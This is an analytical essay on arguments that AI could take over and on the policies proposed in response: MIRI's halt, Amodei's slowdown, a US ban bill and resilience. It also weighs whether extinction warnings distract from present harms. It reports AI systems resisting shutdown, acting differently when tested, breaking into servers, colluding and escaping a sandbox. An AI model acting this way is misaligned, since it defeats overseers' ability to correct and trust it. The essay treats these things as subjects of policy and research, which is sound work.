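MIRI's *The Problem* argues for a halt in four main steps. The first is that AI will not stop improving when it reaches human ability. Within about a year, Go programs went from never beating the worst professionals to never losing to the best.

The second step is that a system able to finish long, difficult tasks will keep pursuing a goal when something gets in its way. The chess program Stockfish changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them. An attempt to retrain or shut down a much more capable system acting in the world would be another obstacle to its goal.

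Third, developers cannot reliably choose the goal, because they reward behaviour and get whatever internal mechanism happens to produce it. People similarly evolved a taste for sugar and fat, which served them well until junk food became available. MIRI adds that nobody can confirm the goal by testing, because a system may behave quite differently once it has a chance of taking over.

The last step in the argument is that humanity would lose. MIRI asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, or about 200 years of thought every week. It admits that experiments would slow them down, but they could prepare many attacks at once and would need only one to work.

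MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. If that figure rested only on the four steps, each would have to be more than 97% likely, given the ones before it. Few people outside MIRI have that much confidence in any of them. But someone who put the risk at 10% could still want a halt if it would work and have few drawbacks.

The third step contradicts the companies most directly, and the evidence on it is mixed. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which supports MIRI's warning about what testing can show. But when OpenAI studied the agents behind the Hugging Face attack, it found causes in their training rewards and instructions that it could change, so researchers can evidently learn something useful from weak systems. Neither side can safely test whether those lessons still apply once a system could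 win.

One commenter on *The Problem* objected that the case for a halt relies on a very fast takeoff, a sudden jump from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If researchers had, say, three years to work with nearly human-level systems first, they might solve problems that look hopeless now. Amodei has since reported that AI began to advance drastically faster in the summer of 2026, mainly because it now helps build its successors. That makes a long window for that work less likely than it seemed when the comment appeared, though it does not show that progress will be sudden.

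A halt also has to work, and MIRI says action by the United States and a few close allies would not be enough. It wants an effective worldwide ban and tight control over what developers need to build these systems, and thinks solving alignment could take several generations of researchers. Yudkowsky had already demanded an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*.

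Such a ban would become harder to enforce over time. If the computation needed for a given ability kept halving every year, after ten years about 100 chips could do what takes 100,000 today. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but 100 chips would fit in one room. A long halt would therefore have to restrict research into more efficient methods as well as hardware, and that would mean policing what scientists study and publish.

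A halt also faces the problem of cheating. Reporters often compare the AI race to the prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Every company would be safer if all of them slowed down, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. MIRI argues that superintelligence would kill whoever builds it along with everyone else, so nobody gains by cheating. If every government and company believed that, the dilemma would largely disappear. But one capable developer that thinks it can control the system is enough to restore the dilemma, so a halt needs to be enforced against such developers.

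The precedents are only modestly encouraging. Bengio recalls that the United States offered in 1946 to put atomic weapons under international control, and that the plan collapsed within a year. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its models offline (Scribner, 2026, *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*). So a government can stop a domestic company from offering a finished model, but stopping secret training abroad is much harder.

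MIRI's most urgent request, more modest than a halt, is for governments to create an "off switch", the means to shut down advanced AI projects if they decide to. Governments would identify the developers, track the hardware, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and settle in advance who gives the order. MIRI points out that an off switch would also help with smaller emergencies, such as AI systems that get stuck responding to one another and clog the internet. Bayesian Investor's *Comments on MIRI’s The Problem* (2025) strongly supports the off switch but doubts the advice to halt for a long time, so it is possible to support this measure without accepting the whole argument.

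### The bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an official summary of the bill, set out two ways for a system to count as superintelligent:

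- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or somebody could easily modify it to do so.
- It has sufficient capabilities to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system. It would also pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. The United States would seek agreements to stop superintelligence in other countries.

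The first definition is broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence, which is AI far beyond people. Here a system need only match them, and the summary doesn't specify whether "human" means an ordinary adult or the best expert. If it means an ordinary adult, a prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale are illegal. The second definition is closer to what the sponsors fear, but no regulator could safely test whether a system can overthrow a government. Under a criminal law, developers need to be able to tell in advance whether building a system would be illegal.

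Other parts of the bill would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. The agency would monitor advanced systems at every stage and supervise the removal of abilities such as defeating shutdown commands. Its monitoring would cover tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, which a law that applies only after release would not.

The sponsors of the proposed ban use both short and long arguments. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes messages from OpenAI's agents and notes that companies once promised to stop if their safeguards fell behind. Those facts are a strong reason for supervision and perhaps for a pause. Justifying a permanent ban also requires the premise that nobody will ever be able to build superintelligence safely. That is more than MIRI claims, since it would lift its own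 ban once scientists agreed that they knew how to do so.

The bill has not become law, and reports differ on whether its sponsors filed it in September. MeriTalk reported that Sanders introduced it on 3 September, but his office called it "forthcoming" that day. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of some AI legislation. However, Stanton (2026) expects that the White House might not welcome a bill (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

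### Amodei's proposal to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) opposes both a ban and the present speed of AI development. He gives the acceleration in AI research and the Hugging Face attack as his reasons for changing course in September. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over much of the world's internet-connected machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

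His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while recognising how hard it is to verify compliance.

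He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Today's models can cheat, deceive and attack computers, so researchers can study these behaviors. He believes that if slowing down gave researchers even another year or two, they could greatly reduce the risk. MIRI expects the same research to take generations. This difference explains most of their disagreement over whether to slow AI development or halt it.

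In November Amodei proposed legislation that would also include risk assessments, testing and audits, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic began with an experimental rule of its own, under which it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later ones more capable. Amodei presents the rule as a small first step, and it is small, since the wait would lengthen the cycle by at most about 12% for a company that trained such a model every four months.

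Amodei still calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and everyone would lose the benefits. He has to assume that governments can coordinate well enough to enforce a slowdown but not a halt. That is possible, because a company gains less by breaking a mild limit than by being the only one to ignore a ban, so a slowdown is easier to agree on. But it may be harder to enforce, because inspectors would have more trouble detecting a company that moves slightly too fast than one that runs a forbidden training run.

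Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposing a slowdown while his company was winning the race. If everyone slows down equally, the leader stays ahead. Amodei writes that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to keep it from writing the rules but a poor reason to reject the slowdown. Amodei's proposal would partly meet the concern, since he wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

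### Resilience instead of restriction

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They reject the choice between letting the right people build superintelligence and letting nobody build it. They also oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI.

They think such limits will be hard to enforce as the cost of building a given model falls, and dangerous if they work. A few companies or agencies would gain great power over everyone else, and society would depend on them never making a serious mistake. If thousands of hospitals and banks use the same two models, a single flaw can hurt them all. If defenders have assumed that criminals lack good models, one leak leaves them exposed.

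The alternative is resilience, which means improving society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, wherever it comes from. Governments could fund early warning systems, require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and help the people who maintain important software use AI to find its flaws. Most of these measures are worthwhile whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology like electricity or something much stranger.

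The obvious reply to the argument for resilience is MIRI's description of a superintelligent adversary. A resilient society can survive many failures because people notice them, repair the damage and learn. An adversary that hid until it could win, then attacked in several ways at once, would leave no time for repair. Better software and vaccines would make its task harder, but it could look for whatever the defenders had missed.

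Defenders could have powerful AI too, and Narayanan and Kapoor count on that. But that AI would have to keep working for the defenders, and the Hugging Face attack showed how readily agents can join in one another's misconduct. This is a reason to use different models for attack simulations, monitoring and defence, and to keep some defences that don't involve AI.

So resilience can be an excellent investment and still leave most of the loss a pessimist expects. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the worst AI disaster will be an ordinary one costing $200 billion, and a 10% chance that a superintelligence will defeat every defence and do at least $100 trillion of damage. The expected losses are $180 billion and at least $10 trillion. Measures that halved the ordinary loss would save $90 billion, less than 1% of the total. Someone who put the chance of the worse disaster at 1 in 100,000 would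 think the same measures removed nearly half of the total expected loss.

These policies can also support one another. Altman said on a podcast in July 2026 that companies might have to slow AI development to give society time to "harden" against its new abilities. A slowdown helps more if people use the time to fix software and prepare hospitals, and a society that recovers well from small accidents can learn more from them before a large one happens.

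The off switch is harder to classify. MIRI recommends it partly as a form of resilience, but it would give somebody the power to shut down a technology that much of the economy depends on. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to concentrated power applies to whoever holds it. Requiring several bodies to approve a shutdown would reduce the danger of abuse but slow the response.

### When one argument supports opposite policies

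| Policy | What it would require | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Careful companies at the frontier | Companies that give up time and revenue for safety, and rivals that copy them | Nobody can stop everyone, care greatly lowers the risk, and the companies' influence outweighs the speed they add |
| Amodei's slowdown | Evaluators inside companies, enforceable limits on the rate of progress, some cooperation with China | A year or two of extra research makes a large difference, and outsiders can check compliance |
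| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal agency, a pause, criminal penalties, agreements abroad | Regulators can recognise superintelligence before anyone builds it, nobody will ever build it safely, and other countries follow |
| MIRI's halt | A worldwide ban, control of advanced chips, monitored sites | Care cannot make superintelligence safe in time, and governments can enforce the ban for as long as it takes |
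| Resilience | Better defences, incident reporting, wide access to AI for defenders | Attacks remain within what a prepared society can survive |

The takeover argument can be true even though people draw incompatible policies from it, just as doctors who agree that a patient has cancer may disagree about whether to operate. But the incompatible policies do show that the argument is incomplete. Its premises about what AI could do must be combined with premises about companies, governments and rivals before they support any policy, and most of the disagreement is over those later premises.

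People on every side tend to support their policy with evidence for claims the other sides also accept. For example, Altman and Amodei signed the 2023 statement on extinction, as did Bengio. The statement therefore cannot be a reason to prefer building to stopping or the reverse. People have used the Hugging Face attack in the same way. Sanders cited it for a ban and Amodei for a slowdown, while Bengio pointed to recent incidents as a reason for staff to resign. The attack is good evidence that companies need better containment and outside supervision, but much weaker evidence about whether China would honour an agreement or whether alignment will take two years or sixty.

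A legislator should therefore ask each side for separate evidence for the premise its proposal depends on. A company that wants to lead would need to give examples of rivals adopting a costly safeguard because the company had adopted it first, or of launches it delayed when a competitor was close behind. A supporter of a halt would need to show that inspectors could find hidden training runs, and explain what they would do about the ones they found.

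The founding of OpenAI is the best support so far for the critics' claim that the long argument changes what people do, and it may well have made matters worse. If OpenAI brought the chatbot boom forward by even a year, researchers lost a year in which they could have prepared, and in 2015 nobody had shown that a company could influence its rivals enough to make up for that. But the lesson for 2026 is limited, because the race no longer depends on the fears of the people who started it. Closing the most careful company now would not recover the lost year and might leave less careful rivals in the lead.

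Both a slowdown and a halt would need ways to locate large collections of chips, place inspectors inside companies and verify what the inspectors report. Governments could develop these before deciding which policy to enforce, and use them to investigate ordinary accidents in the meantime. They should set limits on those powers at the same time, because a government could also use an inspection system built for an emergency to control its critics' access to AI.

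Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The value of that promise to outsiders depends on which test results would convince the company of this, and on whether anyone who owns no shares in it can see those results.

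## Whether extinction warnings draw attention from present harms

On 7 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic because neither it nor his previous employer, OpenAI, was acting responsibly. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time people still at the company publicly backed him. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and be made safe, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers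 reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

Within two days the post had more than 115 million views. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views. The argument had hardly changed, so something else must explain the difference. One possibility is an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. Another is that the public was already angry about AI. Opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, and by September 77% of respondents in one survey were worried about rising electricity prices.

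If the second explanation is right, anger about a present harm helped the extinction warning spread, and the two concerns did not only compete for attention. But Lichtenberg infers this from the timing, and nobody has shown that the people who shared Coxon's post were worried about their electricity bills.

### What the critics objected to

A week after Coxon's post, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had all called for slower AI development. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) found the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum had begun to oppose data centres and AI in classrooms. Lennard argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid dealing with harms everyone already knows about.

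In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball also blames politicians and journalists. Ball argues that they let the AI industry set the terms of the debate and assume that the people who build the technology know best what it will do. On this view, even arguing about whether the risk is 1% or 10% concedes too much to the industry.

Ball's history doesn't quite support the claim that the industry imposed the story, since two of the earlier voices Ball mentions, Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, didn't run AI companies. The point about expertise is stronger. Several steps in Carlsmith's calculation concern what companies and governments will do, and building models doesn't make an engineer an expert on that, though the engineer may know better than anyone how a model behaves in training.

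*Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) makes this complaint through an analogy with consumer drones. When the drones arrived, experienced aviation specialists spent years studying realistic dangers, such as drones hitting passenger jets or falling on people. Greenwood asks readers to imagine that the funding had instead gone to recent graduates and bloggers who feared that superintelligent dogs would grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The aviation specialists would be out of work, and anyone who asked how the dogs would grow thumbs would be called ignorant. Greenwood thinks the United States is treating AI in almost exactly this way.

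The analogy is unfair as a description of the danger, because AI agents have already broken into another company's servers, while no dog has started to grow a thumb. It is more useful as a description of who gets hired. OpenAI's summer would have gone better if experienced security engineers had had the authority to stop its tests. But aviation specialists could take on drones because a falling drone behaves much like other falling objects. Security engineers have less experience with software that uses other software to help it cheat, so AI also needs some new specialists.

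Greenwood says established experts also lost ground because of the Trump administration's campaign against universities and non-profits. If a researcher lost a federal grant because of that campaign, fear of extinction was not the cause. The analogy therefore suggests where to look for displacement, but it doesn't establish how much has occurred.

### The claim of a corporate plot

Some critics go further and suspect that AI companies spread fear of extinction on purpose. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes three versions of this suspicion. The companies may be advertising, since a product dangerous enough to cause extinction would also seem capable of office work. They may want news coverage of extinction to displace coverage of AI's plagiarism and water use. Or they may hope that governments will trust only a few large firms with such a dangerous product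 and ban the rest.

Alexander gives three reasons to reject all of these. First, experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Second, the executives held these views before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2013, when he did not work in technology. Third, he thinks such a plot would be an extremely stupid way to help a company.

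The first two reasons are good evidence that the fear is sincere. Coxon's case also supports this, since he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Financial interest doesn't predict who is worried. For example, Yann LeCun, one of the best-known sceptics, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

The third reason is weaker, because companies sometimes do stupid things, and rules that only large firms can afford to follow could well help large firms. Even completely disproving the plot would not answer Lennard's objection, because a sincere warning can still be convenient for the person who gives it and draw attention from other problems. Establishing motives can't show whether a warning has these effects.

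### The premise that attention is fixed

Critics usually assert that extinction warnings are a distraction without spelling out the reasoning. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it like this:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves, lets AI companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI.
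2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. It therefore distracts from those harms.

They doubt that talk of extinction causes the effects in the first premise. Executives have long dominated policy debates in many industries, and tobacco and energy companies usually did so by playing down risks. OpenAI once seemed to follow that pattern. In 2024 whistleblowers accused it of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety. This part of the reply is now dated, because by September 2026 several chief executives were openly describing future risks.

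The second premise depends on an unstated assumption that attention to one risk reduces attention to the other. That would be true if total attention were fixed and only these two risks competed for it, but neither condition need hold. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 articles about AI in a month, 20 on extinction and 80 on present harms. After a warning about extinction, it prints 200, with 90 on extinction and 110 on present harms. The share about present harms has fallen from 80% to 55%, but the number has risen by 30. A critic of the warning could accurately cite the share, and a defender could accurately cite the number. Even if the newspaper prints the same total number of articles, the extra 100 about AI might have replaced articles on other subjects, such as football.

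Newspapers can add coverage when readers are interested, but committees mostly can't add hearing time. The assumption that attention is fixed may therefore be false for public concern and true for some institutions, so each needs its own evidence.

### Experiments on public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which Hoes and Gilardi published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

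Each study had four groups of participants. One group read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read about immediate harms such as bias, the third read about AI's benefits, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

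The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines, in points on the rating scale. Results marked "significant" remained so after a correction for testing many hypotheses, which reduces the risk of mistaking chance for a real effect.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (significant) | | +0.25 (significant) |
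| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (significant) | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. Six of the seven ratings of immediate harm also went up, when distraction should have lowered them. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

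The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, the largest change in the table, which only just missed significance after the correction. Hoes and Gilardi report this fall and describe the overall results on immediate harms as mixed. Study 3 was larger and did not reproduce the fall. An estimate from its reported result rules out a drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. The paper's title is therefore slightly stronger than the data justify, but any distraction of this kind is probably small.

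*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the experiments as settling the matter. It allows that one worry can sometimes crowd out another, but says people should generally assume that claims of crowding out are false. That goes too far, because the experiments measured only one kind of attention. Participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, without having to choose which article to print or read.

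More importantly, someone can rate both dangers 9 out of 10 in a survey, but a government can't spend the same dollar on both. Suppose an official divides $12 million between two programmes in proportion to concern, which is 8 out of 10 for present harms and 4 for extinction. Present harms get $8 million. A frightening article then raises concern about extinction to 6 and leaves concern about present harms at 8. A survey would show no drop in concern about present harms, but their funding would fall to $6.9 million. If the official also persuaded the treasury to raise the total to $14 million, funding for present harms would return to $8 million.

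The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly accepts the experiments as evidence against the claim that extinction warnings simply distract individuals from present harms, but it treats the warnings' effects on institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulation as an open question. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

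### Polls before and after the alarm

Surveys from 2026 add some evidence from outside the laboratory. In one conducted before the alarm, 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, but 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about privacy and 76% about government surveillance (YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*). Concern about extinction had not displaced concern about these more immediate harms by then.

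People can also be concerned about extinction without making AI a priority. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled in May and June thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A belief that hardly affects people's priorities is unlikely to draw much attention away from anything else.

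By late September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). This can't be compared directly with the earlier 41%, because the questions differ. But 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from when Quinnipiac asked the same question in March. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported a separate poll of 1,277 adults, in which 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The margin of error was three points, so that rise could be chance, but there was no sign of a fall.

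Extinction warnings also did not persuade most people that rogue AI is the main problem. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous agents.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* finds that, between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but stayed almost the same among conservatives, at 44%. If extinction becomes a partisan issue, legislatures may find it harder to pass laws on any kind of AI harm. Extinction warnings could then hinder action on present harms even without drawing attention from them.

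None of these polls asked the same people the same questions about fraud, discrimination or unsafe chatbots both before and after September. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans, especially young adults, became more negative about AI in 2026 after two years of becoming more positive. This general disapproval could reflect concerns about jobs, extinction or homework.

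Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and concluded that public concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They argued that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting action. Coxon's post has since shown that such a warning can reach an enormous audience, but not yet that the audience will stay interested. If the paper is right about what raises public concern, even campaigners who care only about extinction have a reason to keep present harms in the news.

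### What safety researchers work on

Greenwood's complaint is partly about research. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) give the most systematic count of what AI safety research covers. They searched two large academic databases, followed citations from influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 results to 383 papers, which they sorted by the kind of risk each addressed.

The largest group, noise and outliers, dealt with systems that fail when the data are messy or unusual. The next largest dealt with a lack of monitoring. Others studied deliberate attacks on models, or systems that do damage while learning by trial and error. The smallest of the eight groups, undesirable behaviour, is the closest to the takeover argument. It includes work on corrigibility, which is whether a system lets people correct it or switch it off.

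Most of the published research in the review was ordinary engineering, useful for today's systems whatever anyone believes about superintelligence. This counts against the idea that fear of extinction had taken over the whole field, but it doesn't show that present harms were getting enough attention. The reviewers searched for variations on "safe", "robust" and "align", so they might have missed a paper on racial bias in mortgage lending that used none of those words. They also left out papers tied to one narrow application.

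Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search also ended on 1 November 2023 and largely missed unreviewed work from AI companies and online forums, where much of the research on loss of control appears. That research has probably grown a great deal since. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that public discussion has narrowed to existential risk and may have overshadowed decades of engineering. They fear that this puts off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and that people who reject the predictions of doom may come to resist safety measures in general.

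A test for displacement in research would have to track people's jobs as well as published papers. If specialists in discrimination or consumer protection lost their jobs while the same employers hired for work on loss of control, Greenwood would have a strong case. The case would be much weaker if both groups grew, or if the specialists left because a government cancelled their grants. Nobody seems to have collected this information.

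### Where the money went

Most of the available funding figures date from around the first wave of extinction warnings, in spring 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Ford also increased its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, another critic of the industry, from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, but did not say over how many years.

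Swoboda and colleagues take continued funding of this kind as evidence against displacement. It counts against the worst version, in which donors abandon present harms as soon as extinction risk becomes a popular cause. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have predated the warnings. The Ford Foundation also had a long-standing commitment to civil rights, and donors without one may have been easier to divert.

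More recent funding figures for work on present harms are hard to find. For work on extinction risk, Canada and Germany promised Bengio's LawZero a sum in 2026 similar to the foundations' $200 million from 2023, though the LawZero money is public and the two sums are therefore not directly comparable. To show that the LawZero grants displaced work on present harms, a critic would need evidence that either government had turned down or cut a programme on, say, AI fraud to pay for them.

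The most useful missing figure is total spending on AI safety for each year from 2024 to 2026, divided by type of harm and by funder. AI companies would have to contribute data, since they probably spend more on safety than all the foundations combined. They could publish how many employees work on fraud and child safety and how many work on loss of control. The categories would need careful definitions. A monitor that catches an agent stealing passwords, for example, helps prevent both fraud and loss of control, and a company could count it under whichever category made the company look better.

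### What governments put on their agendas

Governments have usually addressed both concerns in laws and orders. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, issued months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. California passed many laws on present harms in the same year its governor vetoed the bill on catastrophic harms.

Some politicians have adopted the critics' view. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and the sexual exploitation of children. But it did not rule out a catastrophe, and noted that there were no good early-warning indicators.

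There is more evidence of displacement at events and organisations with narrow agendas. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers had said that national governments and existing international bodies were best placed to deal with present harms. That division of work is reasonable if those governments and bodies do their part, but ministers at the summit spent most of their time there on existential risk.

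A clearer example came in February 2025, when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Those issues clearly lost priority, but it is less clear that the long-chain argument for existential risk was the reason. The announcement stressed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and the last two are present harms. The government wanted to protect national security and attract AI companies, and neither aim requires a belief in AI takeover.

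The alarm of September 2026 is too recent for a similar test. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) reported that six AI companies signed an accord with the White House within weeks, and later that the midterm elections had favoured candidates who support regulating AI. Neither event shows which harms the next laws will cover. A fair test would compare hearings, staff and enforcement before and after September, and count those devoted to present harms separately.

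Policymakers who divided their attention equally between extinction risk and present harms could still miss a lot. According to the paper on the Global Digital Compact, neither the apocalyptic framing nor the usual list of immediate harms describes what AI may do in poorer countries. Kenya, for instance, had trouble with organised misinformation before today's language models existed. Legislators in Washington or London could deal with every present harm on their own list and still overlook the harms in poorer countries.

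### Measures that serve both concerns

Incident reporting is useful both to people concerned about present harms and to those concerned about extinction. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that separates incidents, in which AI has caused harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. The same system can therefore cover a chatbot that has injured somebody and an agent that nearly did. Its automatically generated entry for Coxon's resignation, OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), classifies the episode as a hazard. But a resignation expresses an opinion about danger, and filing it under the same heading as a near miss that engineers can study, such as an agent escaping from a sandbox, may make the near miss harder to find. A reporting law should also cover near misses explicitly, or it will repeat the weakness that kept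 the Hugging Face attack outside California's rules.

Liability can also address both present harms and the worst ones, since a company that has to pay for the damage its products do has a reason to prevent fraud as well as break-ins. But it works less well as the damage grows. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of harm, so the threat of a lawsuit reflects at most a tenth of the damage. After an extinction, no lawsuit would be possible. Liability is therefore a good main tool for present harms, but the worst harms need rules that apply in advance, with liability only as a supplement.

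Independent testing has the broadest public support. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Inspectors with access to a company's records could check both complaints about a companion chatbot and alerts about an escaping agent on the same visit. But the tests often need different people. Testing hiring software for discrimination requires data about applicants and some knowledge of employment law, whereas testing an agent's hacking ability requires a very secure network.

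This difference limits competition for staff as well as the overlap. A biologist who runs laboratory trials probably wouldn't have audited mortgage software anyway, so hiring her doesn't take her away from it. Competition is greatest for people who could do either job, such as security engineers, general model evaluators and the few legislative staff who understand AI. If a testing team has 1,000 hours before a release and spends 900 on weapons and loss of control, it has 100 left for everything else. A regulator could reserve some hours for each type of risk, or pay for a larger team and delay the release.

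Priorities can also conflict during a model's development. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data. Someone worried about discrimination might put this first, while someone worried about AI takeover might think it does nothing to stop a system from seeking power. They count this as a real trade-off, even though they reject the distraction argument overall.

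### When present harms crowd out future ones

If attention is limited, concentrating on harms a government can already see may also lead it to neglect worse ones that it can't. Victims of present harms can vote, sue and talk to reporters, but a disaster that hasn't happened has no victims, so ordinary politics may well give it too little attention even when nobody is trying to distract anyone.

*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article, argues against the *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of AI doomsday. It contends that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention. Taken too far, this principle would justify spending a whole budget on any sufficiently horrible story, however unlikely. It works best as a rule for deciding what to investigate. A few researchers can look into a remote danger for little money, but restricting what millions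 of people may do requires much better evidence.

Some critics reply that separate work on takeover is unnecessary because the danger really comes from human failings such as carelessness, greed and malice. They argue that society already has good reasons to restrain these failings, and that doing so would also prevent the future disaster. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. They agree that it covers many serious risks, but say people may need to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most. OpenAI's message board is an example. An expert in consumer fraud would have had little reason to ask whether test agents were leaving notes for one another, but people who worry about takeover had been writing for years about AI systems that collude.

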